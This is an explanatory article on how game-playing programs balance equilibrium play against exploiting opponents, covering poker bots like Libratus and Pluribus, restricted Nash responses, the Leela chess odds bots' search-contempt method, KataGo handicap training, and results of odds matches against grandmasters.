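Here a and b are the two players' strategies, and u(a, b) is the first player's average winnings. On the left, the first player chooses a strategy, and the opponent, knowing it, chooses the most damaging reply. On the right, the opponent chooses first. The first player does equally well either way, so they lose nothing by revealing their strategy, provided it includes random choices where needed.

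An equilibrium strategy achieves the maximum on the left. A program can find one from the rules of the game alone. It has to allow for every reply an opponent could make, but it doesn't need to know which replies a particular opponent tends to choose. If the rules favour neither side, or if the players take turns playing each side, the value is zero and an equilibrium strategy never loses on average.

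In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to pick each option a third of the time. Against someone who always plays rock, it wins, loses and ties equally often, although paper would win every round. It can't beat anyone else either, because every option does equally well against it.

Most games also allow plain mistakes. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth option, twig, that lost to the other three. An equilibrium player would never choose twig and would win every time the opponent did, without having to predict that choice. Brown and Sandholm (2019) point out that even tying with an equilibrium strategy may be difficult in complex games. They also note that every program that had surpassed people at a two-player zero-sum game, from checkers to Go, was built to approximate an equilibrium rather than to find opponents' weaknesses.

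### Poker without a model of people

Poker is a good test because equilibrium play includes bluffing, which looks like an attempt to exploit the other player's psychology. In no-limit Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards and shares five others, which appear in stages over four rounds of betting. A player can fold, call (match the bet) or raise by almost any amount. If a player bets only with strong cards, the opponent learns when to fold, so a good strategy also bets with some weak ones. A program can calculate how often to bluff without knowing whether its opponent is timid.

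The usual method is counterfactual regret minimisation. The program starts by playing at random against a copy of itself. After each simulated hand, it calculates how much better or worse it would have done by choosing each alternative action. It adds the difference to a running total for that action, called its regret, and plays actions with high regret more often in later hands.

For example, if the program plays rock and its copy plays paper, the program loses 1. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won, so the regret for paper rises by 1 and for scissors by 2. In the next round, the program plays paper a third of the time and scissors two-thirds. The copy adapts in turn. In a two-player zero-sum game, the program's average strategy approaches an equilibrium.

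Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, far too many to go through one by one. Brown and Sandholm's (2017) program Libratus instead began by solving a simplified game that treated similar hands and similar bets as identical. During play, it then calculated a more detailed strategy for the later stages of each hand.

In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four leading specialists, who shared a prize pool of $200,000. It won 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands and finished ahead of each of them. A program no better than the professionals would have had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of doing so well.

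Libratus did not learn from human hands and mostly did not try to exploit its opponents, but it did use some information about them. Overnight, it calculated responses to bet sizes that the professionals had used often in the first round of betting and that its simplified game covered poorly. The professionals were good at finding potential weaknesses, so their bets showed where the program's strategy was still rough. These repairs corrected flaws in Libratus's own strategy, and Brown and Sandholm say that the repairs work against all opponents.

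### Pluribus and the six-player game

Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's next program, played the six-player version. It learned its basic strategy entirely by playing against itself for eight days on one server, which would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. It did not adapt to its opponents' habits. When it searched ahead during a hand, it allowed for each player later folding, calling or raising more often than its basic strategy would. This kept its play balanced, because a one-sided strategy would do badly against some of those responses.

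Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus against professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. In the first test, one copy played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, from a group of 13. It won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, after a statistical correction for luck. In the second test, two other professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies, and Pluribus won by an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The standard errors were 25 and 15 thousandths, so Pluribus was fairly clearly the stronger player, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

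Some of Pluribus's bets went against expert opinion. Most human players avoid the donk bet, in which a player who ended one betting round with a call opens the next with a bet. They see it as a weak move, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where Brown and Sandholm developed the program. Pluribus made donk bets far more often than professionals do. Players also generally consider it a mistake to enter a hand by just matching the big blind, unless they have already put in half of it. Pluribus's training confirmed this view, as the program tried the move early on and gradually gave it up.

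Pluribus had no data on people, so it can't have chosen donk bets because people respond badly to them. The professionals may still have responded badly, since they had seen so few, but the match results don't show how much this helped Pluribus. Darren Elias, one of the two professionals who each played alone against five copies of the program, thought its main strength was mixing its actions at random. In a statement that Smithsonian Magazine quotes, he said that people try to do this too, but most can't do it perfectly and consistently. Balanced play does little to punish predictable opponents, so mixing probably helped Pluribus mainly by giving its opponents no patterns to exploit.

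The minimax guarantee doesn't cover Pluribus, because it holds only for two players. Brown and Sandholm use the Lemonade Stand Game to show why. Players simultaneously choose places on a ring, and each wants to be as far as possible from the others. In equilibrium they are evenly spaced, but there are infinitely many ways to arrange this. For three players on a clock face, 12, 4 and 8 is one equilibrium and 1, 5 and 9 is another. If two players choose 12 and 8 from the first and the third chooses 5 from the second, the combination isn't an equilibrium, because the third would do better at 4. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where any equilibrium strategy for one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

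Equilibria are also much harder to find with more than two players, and regret minimisation is no longer guaranteed to find one. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to beat people consistently in practice, and the evidence that they succeeded comes from match results rather than a theorem.

### What it costs to exploit an opponent

Suppose someone plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always answering with paper gains a net 0.25 wins per round on average, while equilibrium play breaks even. But an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round. A post on the chess site Lichess, *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, uses the same game to explain that "to exploit someone, you have to become exploitable yourself".

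Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, proposed a compromise, the restricted Nash response, for a program whose model of its opponent may be inaccurate. The program plays its side of an equilibrium of a modified game, in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can do anything otherwise. This is ordinary equilibrium play when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1.

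When p is 75%, the restricted Nash response to the player who likes rock plays paper two-thirds of the time, rock one-third of the time, and never scissors. The table compares it with a cruder compromise, which plays paper in a random third of the rounds and the equilibrium strategy in the rest.

| Strategy | Average gain against the player who likes rock | Average loss against the worst opponent |
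|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |
| Crude compromise | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Restricted Nash response | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The two compromises risk the same amount, but the restricted response gains twice as much. It drops scissors, which is the worst choice against someone who likes rock, and keeps rock as protection against an opponent who switches to scissors.

Johanson and colleagues tested the method on programs that played two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes. One of them, A60, was a failed experiment that could lose more than twice as much as a player who folded every hand. The table gives the average winnings of three strategies, in thousandths of a bet per hand. The seven other programs include the near-equilibrium program, which scores 0 against a copy of itself.

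| Strategy | Against A60 | Average against the seven other programs |
|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium | 93 | 51 |
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −472 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | 582 | 7 |

The best response won 23 times as much from A60 as near-equilibrium play did, but it lost heavily to every other program. The researchers chose p so that the restricted response would lose only about 100 in the worst case. It won six times as much from A60 as near-equilibrium play did and roughly broke even against the rest. If opponents were drawn at random from these programs, the restricted response would do better than near-equilibrium play when more than about one in twelve were A60. The best response would do better than near-equilibrium play only when more than about one in five were.

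Restricted responses also depend less on the details of the model, which matters because no model of a person is exact. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, were very similar. Against S1239, a best response designed for it won 106, but one designed for S1399 won only 75. The corresponding restricted responses won 111 and 105. Johanson and colleagues conclude that the method exploits only general weaknesses, which similar opponents are likely to share.

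According to Jeary and Turrini, Ganzfried and Sandholm showed in 2015 that a program can exploit an opponent without putting the minimax guarantee at risk, disproving their own conjecture. Their method relies on gifts, which are mistakes that lose even against equilibrium play. The program starts with a budget of zero and plays an equilibrium strategy. When the opponent makes a gift, the program adds the gift's value to the budget. It may then play a best response to its model of the opponent, as long as the most this could lose on average is within the budget. A gift's value is the average loss that the mistake guarantees, so a lucky hand doesn't increase the budget.

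Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, meaning options that lose to the equilibrium strategy, so nobody can safely exploit an opponent's preference for rock. If the game adds twig, an option that does lose to the equilibrium strategy, and the opponent plays it once, the equilibrium player gains 1 and can risk that gain by playing paper in the next round.

Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms require an exact equilibrium, which is infeasible to compute for games as large as no-limit hold'em. Jeary and Turrini adapted them to approximate equilibria. Their version guarantees only that the program does no worse on average than its original strategy would against the worst possible opponent.

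*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* describes a program that uses restricted responses. Before playing one, the program calculates how much it could lose against a perfect opponent and rejects it if the loss exceeds a set limit. A wrong model of the opponent can then reduce the program's winnings but can't push its worst-case loss above the limit. Against one opponent, a restricted response with p at 50% captured 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies a similar limit even to the hands a program plays to learn about its opponent.

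Learning about a poker opponent takes many hands, especially if the opponent makes small departures from equilibrium at many points, as people often do, rather than one large one. Brown and Sandholm wrote in 2019 that outside small games, existing methods for exploiting opponents needed too much data to compete with human ability.

### Playing from a lost position

In a lost chess position, every move loses against perfect replies, so equilibrium play does not help choose between moves. Setting a trap cannot make the result worse, but an engine without a model of its opponent has no basis for preferring a trap to any other move.

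In the 2023 blog post *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal described playing against a handicapped Stockfish 14. The blogger is an amateur with an estimated rating of about 1100 and would have about a 1 in 1.3 million chance of beating the engine in an ordinary game, according to the Elo formula.

| Stockfish started without | Material missing | titotal's results |
|---|---|---|
| A queen | 9 | Lost 1 game out of 10 |
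| Two bishops | 6 | Won 2 games and lost 2 |
| A rook | 5 | Won 1 game out of about 50 |

titotal also tried a few games in which Stockfish started without a knight, and lost them all.

titotal's strategy was to avoid obvious blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. At queen odds, titotal started with 39 points of material against 30, a lead of 30%. If both sides exchanged all their knights and bishops, the count would be 27 to 18, a lead of 50%, and Stockfish would have few pieces left to attack with.

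Two bishops are worth only a point more than a rook, but the results were very different. Four games are too few to measure a success rate, but titotal attributed the difference to the rook usually staying in the corner until late in the game. At rook odds, titotal therefore began on almost equal terms. By the time the extra rook could join in, Stockfish had usually won back much of the missing material.

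The essayist gwern and other readers objected that the experiment underestimates what a strong player could do from these positions. Stockfish chooses moves as if its opponent were strong, so it exploits mistakes but won't accept a slightly worse position to make them more likely. A strong human player giving odds would avoid the exchanges that titotal relied on and complicate the position. Readers also pointed out that Stockfish's developers had designed and tested it for games that start with equal forces, not for games it starts without a queen.

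titotal had partly anticipated the first objection, suggesting that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish at odds by choosing traps that would be hard for that particular opponent. As a child, titotal often lost at queen odds to a father who played in local tournaments and was far weaker than Stockfish. This is poor evidence for the objection, though, because the child was also a much weaker player and, by titotal's account, often blundered pieces.

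titotal used the queen-odds games to argue that a large enough advantage in resources could defeat a more intelligent AI. The rook-odds games point the other way. Stockfish started from a position that was almost certainly lost and still won nearly every game, without any model of its opponent. Its strength was enough to make up for a missing rook against an amateur, but not for a missing queen. Programs built for odds games, which take human mistakes into account, have since done far better without the queen.

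## How is a program made to aim at human mistakes?

The best-documented programs of this kind are the Leela odds bots, which play on Lichess without a knight, a rook, a queen or a combination of pieces. Volunteers built them from the ordinary Leela engine, which chooses moves as if its opponent were as strong as itself. They first used a setting that lowers the opponent's assumed strength. In 2024 they retrained the network on odds games, and in February 2025 they changed how the bots search.

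### Assuming a weaker opponent

Contempt is a setting that makes a chess engine play as if its opponent were weaker. Since 2019, Leela Chess Zero's network has estimated the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately, instead of only an expected result. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023) introduced a form of contempt that adjusts all three estimates. The user enters a rating for the engine's side and the rating gap to its opponent, and the engine rescales its estimates. Lower ratings reduce the estimated chance of a draw, because weaker players make more decisive mistakes. A larger gap raises the estimated chance of a win and lowers that of a loss. Sadler, in *Setting up WDL contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, describes using the setting to find openings that maximise the chances of beating an opponent rated 400 points lower.

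The rescaling mostly benefits sharp positions, in which either side could easily go wrong. ChessEngineLab, in *Evaluating Sharpness using LC0's WDL*, gives a measure of sharpness that came from a Leela developer. If W and L are the estimated chances of winning and losing, the sharpness is

(2 / (ln(1/W − 1) + ln(1/L − 1)))²

It is close to 0 in a dead draw and rises as draws become less likely. Ajedrecista (*WDL contempt of Lc0 is inversely proportional to (drawelo)^2*) and another forum user traced the formula to a simple model of game results. In that model, an advantage of 200 rating points multiplies the odds of winning by √10, or about 3.2, and divides the odds of losing by the same number. The table applies this to two invented moves. Leela's own calculation is more elaborate but works in the same direction.

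| Move | Win / draw / loss against an equal | Expected result | Win / draw / loss against a weaker player | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet (sharpness 0.2) | 10% / 80% / 10% | 0.00 | 26% / 71% / 3% | +0.23 |
| Sharp (sharpness 6) | 35% / 20% / 45% | −0.10 | 63% / 16% / 21% | +0.42 |

With contempt, the engine plays the sharp move instead of the quiet one, even though an equal opponent would do better against the sharp move. The quiet move offers less to gain because it leads to a draw 71% of the time, even against the weaker player.

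The setting does not specify which mistakes the opponent will make. Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) explains that the setting simulates the results of players at a given level without weakening the search, which still finds tactics those players would miss. The engine therefore predicts worse results for a weaker opponent in sharp positions, but it still searches for that opponent's best replies.

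The right ratings to enter were also hard to find. The developers had fitted the original version to games between top engines, where rating gaps have a different meaning. To simulate a player rated 2700 against one rated 2300, a user had to enter 2750 and 2550. If the user entered the real ratings, the engine usually overestimated both the gap and the number of mistakes each side would make. A later version corrected this.

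Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* says the first odds bot was set to rate its human opponent at 2800 and itself at 3300. On the human scale, only the world's best few players are above 2800, so these settings modelled a very strong opponent. After more than 1,800 games, the developers had reduced the gap from 500 points to 450, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*.

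Contempt worked less well when more pieces were missing. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* reports that the network, which had learned from games with equal forces, seemed to "hallucinate" missing bishops back onto the board and so neglected the pawns that were weak without them. Contempt also adjusted only the evaluations, not the probabilities that the network gives to moves before any search. A short search would therefore mostly return Leela's usual moves, so the developers recommended searching at least 10,000 positions.

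### Retraining the network on odds games

To train a network for odds games, the volunteers needed games in which a strong engine started with fewer pieces than a human-like opponent. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes knight-odds games between Leela with contempt and an engine that emulated strong human play. For queen odds, notune produced the training games with Maia 1900, a model trained to imitate human players rated around 1900 (*LeelaQueenOdds*).

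Grandmaster Larry Kaufman writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that each odds network took between 100,000 and 500,000 games to train. AlphaZero took 44 million. The odds networks needed far fewer because they started as ordinary Leela networks that already played chess well. Kaufman thinks starting from scratch would take millions of games but might eventually produce stronger networks.

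The retraining changes what an evaluation means. In self-play, a network learns to predict the result against an equally strong opponent. If it trains against an imitation of a person, it learns to predict the result against that imitation. The queen-odds network evaluates its starting position, a queen down, as equal, while an ordinary engine evaluates it as lost. Both can be right because they are predicting games against different opponents.

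The network evaluates the starting position as equal, so the bot might accept a draw. The settings notune recommends therefore count a draw as −0.4 instead of 0 when the bot plays White, so the bot plays on unless its predicted score for doing so is below −0.4.

Kolby McGowan, who generates games for the project, explained in reply to Kaufman's post that in the training games the odds-giver always plays White and the human-like program always plays Black. A single network can then learn strong odds play for White and human play for Black, which lets the search look for moves that people are likely to miss. But the network learns to give odds only as White, so when a bot plays Black, the program has to swap the colours before the network evaluates a position.

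The new networks also needed less search to find reasonable moves. Leela Chess Zero's developers no longer needed the contempt setting to account for how difficult a position was, because the network had learned this from game results. The network also played much better with several pieces missing.

What a network learns at one handicap seems useful at others. All four of the bots that existed in 2024 used Marcogio9's knight-odds network. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) says that the bot that gives a queen for a knight still has no network of its own and uses one made for rook odds. This suggests that the networks have learned fairly general ways of playing against weaker opponents, not just traps that work from one starting position.

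However, the networks learned from the mistakes of programs that imitate people. Maia predicts only about half of human moves and chooses its own without looking ahead, so a trap that works against it could fail against a person who stops to calculate. As a safeguard, notune tested a network against Maia 2200, which the network hadn't trained against, although a second imitation model may share some of the first one's faults. Kaufman also tests new versions mainly against human-like networks. In December 2025, a larger network for queen odds gained about 50 Elo points against such programs, and he reported that early games against people seemed to show a similar or larger gain.

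### Why more search made the bots worse

Until 2025, searching more positions improved the bots' play up to a point and then made it worse, whereas an ordinary engine gets stronger as it searches further. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) puts that point at around 800 positions a move for queen odds, 10,000 for rook odds and 20,000 for knight odds.

The cause was the search that Leela had taken over from AlphaZero. It builds a tree of possible moves by starting from the current position many times and following one line a little further each time. At every position s on the way, it follows the move a with the highest value of

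Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

This rule is called PUCT. N(s,a) is the number of times the search has followed the move, called its visits, and Σ_b N(s,b) is the total number of visits for all moves in that position. Q(s,a) is the average value, for the player making the move, of the positions the search has reached through it. P(s,a) is the probability the network gives the move, and c is a constant that controls how much the search explores.

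The second part of the formula is large for moves to which the network assigns a high probability and which the search has seldom tried. It shrinks as the search visits a move more often, so Q matters more and more. Early visits therefore go mainly to moves with a high probability, and later visits go mainly to the moves that have had the best results so far.

Concentrating the search on the best moves is a sensible way for a program to choose its own moves, but it assumes the opponent will play better than a person would. The odds network has learned to expect human moves from Black, so the search first examines replies a person might choose. If it runs long enough, it finds Black's best reply and concentrates on it, however unlikely a person is to play it. The bot then prepares for an engine-like defence, against which a player without a queen has no good moves, and stops setting traps.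 At that point, Joshi says, its play begins to resemble that of the strongest ordinary engines, which are worse at odds chess.

This may also explain why the limit was lowest for queen odds. A bot without a queen depends much more on its opponent's mistakes than a bot missing only a knight, which can still get decent positions against good defence.

### Search-contempt

Joshi's solution, search-contempt, changes the search only at positions where the opponent is to move. Each of these follows PUCT until it has received a set number of visits, N_scl. The program then records how those visits were divided among the replies. From that point on, it ignores PUCT there and picks each reply at random, with probability

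N_scl(s,a) / N_scl

where N_scl(s,a) is the number of visits the reply had when the program froze the distribution. At its own positions, the program continues to use PUCT. If N_scl is infinite, nothing ever freezes and the search is the ordinary one.

Suppose N_scl is 10 and the program, on a scale from −1 to +1, can either play a sound move worth −0.6 or set a trap. The opponent can answer the trap with a natural capture, worth +0.8 to the program, or with a refutation, worth −1.0. The refutation looks unpromising at first, so it receives only three of the first ten visits, and the capture receives seven. The trap is then worth

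0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × (−1.0) = +0.26

which is much better than the sound move. If the search visits the position another 990 times, about 693 visits will go to the capture and 297 to the refutation, so the assumed chance of a mistake stays at 70%. The extra visits still improve the program's plans for what to do after each reply.

Ordinary search starts from the same ten visits, but it doesn't stop looking for the opponent's best reply. Suppose the network gives the capture a probability of 70% and the refutation 30%, c is 1.5, and the search now knows what both replies are worth. From the opponent's point of view, the capture is worth −0.8 and the refutation +1.0, so the PUCT values are

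capture: −0.8 + 1.5 × 0.7 × √10 / 8 ≈ −0.38

refutation: 1.0 + 1.5 × 0.3 × √10 / 4 ≈ 1.36

The next visit and those after it go to the refutation. By the 32nd visit, 25 have gone to the refutation and the trap's average value has dropped to about −0.61, so the program now rates the sound move higher. More visits would bring the trap's value closer to −1.0.

Search-contempt makes the better choice only if enough opponents fall for the trap. If a fraction p of opponents make the capture, the trap is worth 0.8p − (1 − p), which is more than −0.6 when p is above about 22%. The trap would therefore still be the better choice even if the program's estimate of 70% were far too high. But if only 15% of opponents made the capture, the trap would be worth −0.73, and ordinary search's choice would be better.

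Joshi, writing as amjshl, suggests in *Search-contempt implementation of Leela Chess Zero* thinking of N_scl as the number of positions the opponent can search, so a stronger opponent calls for a higher number. notune's settings for queen odds use 40 when the bot plays White, out of 15,000 positions searched per move. Kaufman (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, describes 40 as the estimated level of a "fair" opponent at those odds. He tunes the settings for each network and handicap rather than for each opponent, so a bot models a grandmaster in much the same way as a club player.

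### The queen-odds test

Joshi compared the two kinds of search at queen odds against a fixed opponent. The table gives the percentage of games each version won.

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% |

Ordinary search improved between 100 and 800 positions, then lost almost all of that gain by 20,000. Search-contempt improved at every step, and with 100 positions it was already better than ordinary search with 20,000. The two versions differ only in how they choose the opponent's replies during the search. If ordinary search had been failing for a reason other than how it chose those replies, such as poor evaluations deep in the tree, freezing the replies would probably not have reversed the trend.

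Joshi does not name the opponent or give the number of games, and testing against a single fixed opponent can't show how well the method works against people with different habits. When the Lichess bots adopted search-contempt, *Major upgrade to Leela Odds Bots* (Kaufman, 2025) reported a substantial improvement against other programs at all four handicaps, but Kaufman did not yet know how much it would help against people. Joshi later put the gain against people online at about 150 Elo points, and notune puts the improvement at 200.

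### The cost of expecting mistakes

A frozen distribution can also make the program miss good replies entirely. If a reply gets none of the first 40 visits, the program never picks it afterwards, even if it wins immediately. One user complained to Kaufman that the queen-odds bot occasionally made one-move blunders, sometimes right out of the opening. Kaufman thought the limit of 40 was the likely cause, and said that a bot has to assume rather weak replies to win without a queen.

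Joshi gives a clear example from a game in which a program with N_scl set to 5 played itself. White had an equal position and could have kept it equal with a rook move. It pushed a pawn instead, because the network evaluated the resulting position at 0.004, when it was actually losing for White, at −0.82. Five visits were too few to correct the network's misjudgement, so the position was as deceptive for the program as for its opponent.

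The volunteers have since compromised by dividing the bots' search in two, according to McGowan. One part still uses PUCT at the opponent's positions, which prevents most of the blunders, and the other samples from the frozen replies. The sampled share grows as the search goes on. McGowan says the search still "eventually refutes itself" and stops trying tricks. One possible fix is to let a human-like network run its own small search at each of the opponent's positions, so that its replies can't benefit from everything the main search has found.

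### What the bots' play looks like

The bots play moves that ordinary engines would reject. In an example from Lichess, one retreats a knight to avoid an exchange, although this worsens its position and a player of its own strength would probably punish the move. The bots also choose pawn structures that few people have experience with. Leela Chess Zero reported in 2026 that the bot that gives a queen for a knight often aimed for a closed position, where its opponent couldn't easily see how to win without giving some material back. People who beat it needed more than 70 moves on average.

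Some of these habits would make sense against any opponent. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, says that the side with less material should avoid even exchanges whoever the opponent is, for the same reason that titotal, with more material, sought them against Stockfish. Refusing an exchange is therefore evidence that a program is aiming at people only if the refusal would do more harm than good against a strong engine, as the knight retreat probably would have.

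A program doesn't need a model of people to play for complicated positions, either. When Joshi had copies of an ordinary Leela network play each other from the normal starting position with N_scl set very high, they exchanged pieces quickly and drew most games. With N_scl at 5, each copy assumed that the other searched very little, and as a result they played about as many decisive games as draws. Almost every game had complications such as trapped pieces and long-term sacrifices. From a quick look through the games, Joshi estimated that interesting positions were 20 to 30 times as common.

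### KataGo's unequal games

KataGo, an open-source Go program, learned to play against weaker opponents on the same principle. In *KataGo new run* (January 2020), its developer, lightvector, described adding a small number of unequal games to its self-play training. In these games, one side searches up to eight times as much as the other, but its opponent receives either extra stones on the board or extra points. The network receives an additional input indicating which side it is playing.

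The stronger side learns to make the game messy, and the weaker side learns to keep it simple and secure. The weaker side never plays badly on purpose. Since the same network plays both sides, it will also learn to avoid any trick that works too often. The tactics that survive are general ones, which lead to positions that are hard for anyone who searches less.

When KataGo gives a handicap in a real game, it searches normally for both players. The only change is that its network now estimates how a strong player would do against a weak one from each position. Contempt in chess works similarly, but Leela's developers derived their adjustment from a rating formula, while KataGo learned its adjustment from games.

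The training changed how KataGo opens handicap games. Earlier versions began by invading all four corners at a spot called the 3-3 point. The new version stopped doing this but still tended to play the move in even games. lightvector guessed that the move settles a corner too quickly and makes the game too easy for a weaker opponent.

But the weaker side in these games is still KataGo, and lightvector, KataGo's developer, expected it to play at least as well as very strong amateurs even with little search. Its difficulties are those of a good engine that has searched too little. People also miss moves because a familiar idea gets in the way, and KataGo's training doesn't imitate that. Lightvector believes, without hard data, that top human players are still better than KataGo at giving large handicaps to much weaker players, and that anyone building a program for this should start by modelling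 human games.

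## How large a disadvantage can such a program overcome?

The answer depends on who the opponent is and how long they have to think. In chess notation, 3+2 means a blitz game in which each player gets three minutes plus two seconds for every move. One-minute games are called bullet, games of roughly 10 to 30 minutes rapid, and games of an hour or more classical. The Leela odds bots play at blitz speed or faster whatever the limit, so a longer game gives only the person more time to think.

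The table lists the main results. All the named opponents are grandmasters.

| Opponent | Date | Leela's handicap | Time limit | Score (Leela first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara | March 2024 | Knight | 5+3, then 3+2 and 3+1 | 3–7 |
| Aleksandr Lenderman | 2024 | Knight | 15+10 | 15–3 |
| Awonder Liang | December 2024 | Knight | 3+2 and slower | 9½–4½ |
| Joel Benjamin | January 2025 | Knight | 60+30 | 3½–4½ |
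| Fabiano Caruana | January 2025 | Knight | 3+2 | 8½–½ |
| Hikaru Nakamura | May 2025 | Knight | 3+2 | 14–2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Mid-2025 | Rook | 3+2 | 9½–4½ |
| 17 players in Jerusalem | November 2025 | Rook | 90+30 | 22–9 |
| Jeffery Xiong | March 2026 | Queen for a knight | 3+1 | 14–20 |

### Knight odds

Before the Leela bots, the engine Komodo Dragon had the best record against grandmasters at knight odds and a 15+10 time control. Over three matches it won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10, according to Marcogio9.

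Leela also did badly in its first match, against Navara, when the bot still used an ordinary network with a contempt setting. Sadler (2024) reports in *GM David Navara* that Navara had prepared by playing through more than 250 games by hand. Navara won the first two games so easily that he shortened the time limit to give the bot a better chance.

Nine months later Liang, who had almost the same rating as Navara, faced a bot whose network had trained on odds games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives both players' results at 3+2. Navara won four games, drew one and lost one, while Liang drew four and lost six. By the Elo formula, their scores of 75% and 20% are about 430 points apart. The samples are tiny, and Navara may have prepared more thoroughly, but luck alone probably doesn't explain so large a difference. Weak hardware probably doesn't explain it either, since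 the bot that lost to Navara ran on four powerful graphics cards.

The trained network had already beaten Lenderman in an unofficial match, winning 14 games, drawing 2 and losing 2. It then did even better against the world's best players in blitz. Caruana managed one draw in nine games. Nakamura won his first game and intended to stop after three, but after losing the next two he kept playing in the hope of a second win. He lost 13 of the 16 games, ten of them in a row. Kaufman (2025) says in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that this was still much better than other top players had done. Players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, without a win.

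Benjamin's match was the first at knight odds in which a grandmaster had an hour or more. Benjamin, a former US champion who advised IBM's Deep Blue team in 1997, had played hundreds of practice games against the odds bots. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes Kaufman's report that Benjamin won the first two games, lost one and drew five. After the first day, the bot's operators let it search 30,000 positions a move instead of 20,000, and it won the rest of the match 3–2. Kaufman said the improvement could be a coincidence. Leela drew the last game from a losing endgame, and a win there would have let it tie the match.

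### Rook odds and larger handicaps

Nakamura expected an extra rook to help him much more than an extra knight. He also had the first move in 8 of the 14 games, but he won only two. Kaufman concludes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that rook odds are larger than knight odds, but by less than many people had thought. Counting a particular pawn as 1 at the start of the game, he values a knight at 3, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8. This fits titotal's impression that an extra rook helps little early in the game.

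The Jerusalem event was a stricter test than most online games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that 19 players met at a chess club, where the organisers could rule out cheating and paid prizes for wins and draws. Most players thought at a real board and entered each move online only when they were ready. At rook odds, the bot won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents' official ratings ranged from 1900 to 2463 and averaged 2166. The bot's performance rating (the rating that would predict its score) was 2321.

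That figure may be too low, because 12 of the 17 players who faced rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often better than their ratings. The bot's performance rating against titled players alone was 2417. The Leela Chess Zero project attributes the difference to weaker players accepting the early draws the bot allows, while stronger ones play on. But the titled players drew 5 of their 17 games and the others only 3 of 14, so underrated juniors seem a more likely explanation.

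The queen-for-knight challenge of March 2026 offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. The bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games, played at 3+0, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. According to Leela Chess Zero, only two people came close to an even score over more than 400 further games. Felix Xie, an international master, lost 25–32. Xiong, whose official blitz rating was above 2700, had a losing record on his first day but won 20–14 overall. He said that playing many one-minute games against the full queen-odds bot had helped him. Kaufman then offered the same prize for beating a bot without both knights at 3+0, and expected that winning it would probably take another player of about Xiong's strength.

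When the bot plays without its queen, only very fast games are still hard for the best players. Nakamura drew a bullet match at queen odds. Kaufman reports that between November 2024 and late January 2025, the bot won 338, drew 50 and lost 58 one-minute games against people with Lichess bullet ratings above 3000. Those ratings are far higher than official ones, but the opponents were still among the site's best bullet players.

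Benjamin's practice games give the cleanest comparison between handicaps, because the same person played them all at the same time control (10+3). The figures come from Kaufman (2024), *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*.

| Leela's handicap | Benjamin's score at 10+3 |
|---|---|
| Queen | 94% |
| Rook, with Benjamin moving first | 43% |
| Rook | 28% |
| Knight | 10% |

By the Elo formula, increasing the handicap from a knight to a rook was equivalent to giving him about 210 rating points, and increasing it from a rook to a queen about 640. In rapid games, the largest handicap the bot could give this grandmaster and still win more than it lost was therefore between a rook and a queen.

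### How the bots win

A player who starts a rook ahead can usually make a mistake and still win. In Leela Chess Zero's account of the Jerusalem games, the bot gradually reduced its disadvantage until one serious error by its opponent made the game close, and it then usually won after further small errors. The decisive mistakes were usually subtle and came in complicated positions. A master could usually work out such positions with enough time, but the bot kept creating them until its opponent overlooked something. The five people who won simplified into a winning endgame.

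Every winner had an accuracy of at least 97% on Lichess, while some players lost with accuracies of 90% to 92%. Leela Chess Zero concludes that winning with an extra rook takes near-perfect play. But 97% is less demanding than it sounds, because Lichess calculates accuracy from how much each move lowers a player's winning chances, according to Stockfish. Someone who starts a rook ahead and keeps the advantage will get a high accuracy almost automatically, even with moves that are far from the best. The accuracies do show that the people who lost had played well by ordinary standards for most of the game.

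Although Leela generally avoids exchanges, Sadler points out that it often makes them when this removes an opponent's most active piece, and then uses its pawns to restrict those that remain. In one blitz game, a player rated 2354 tried to return the extra piece for a pawn to break up Leela's initiative. A person would probably have taken the piece back, but Leela castled. The player's knights and bishop had few good squares, and nine moves later Leela trapped a rook that had gone deep into White's position.

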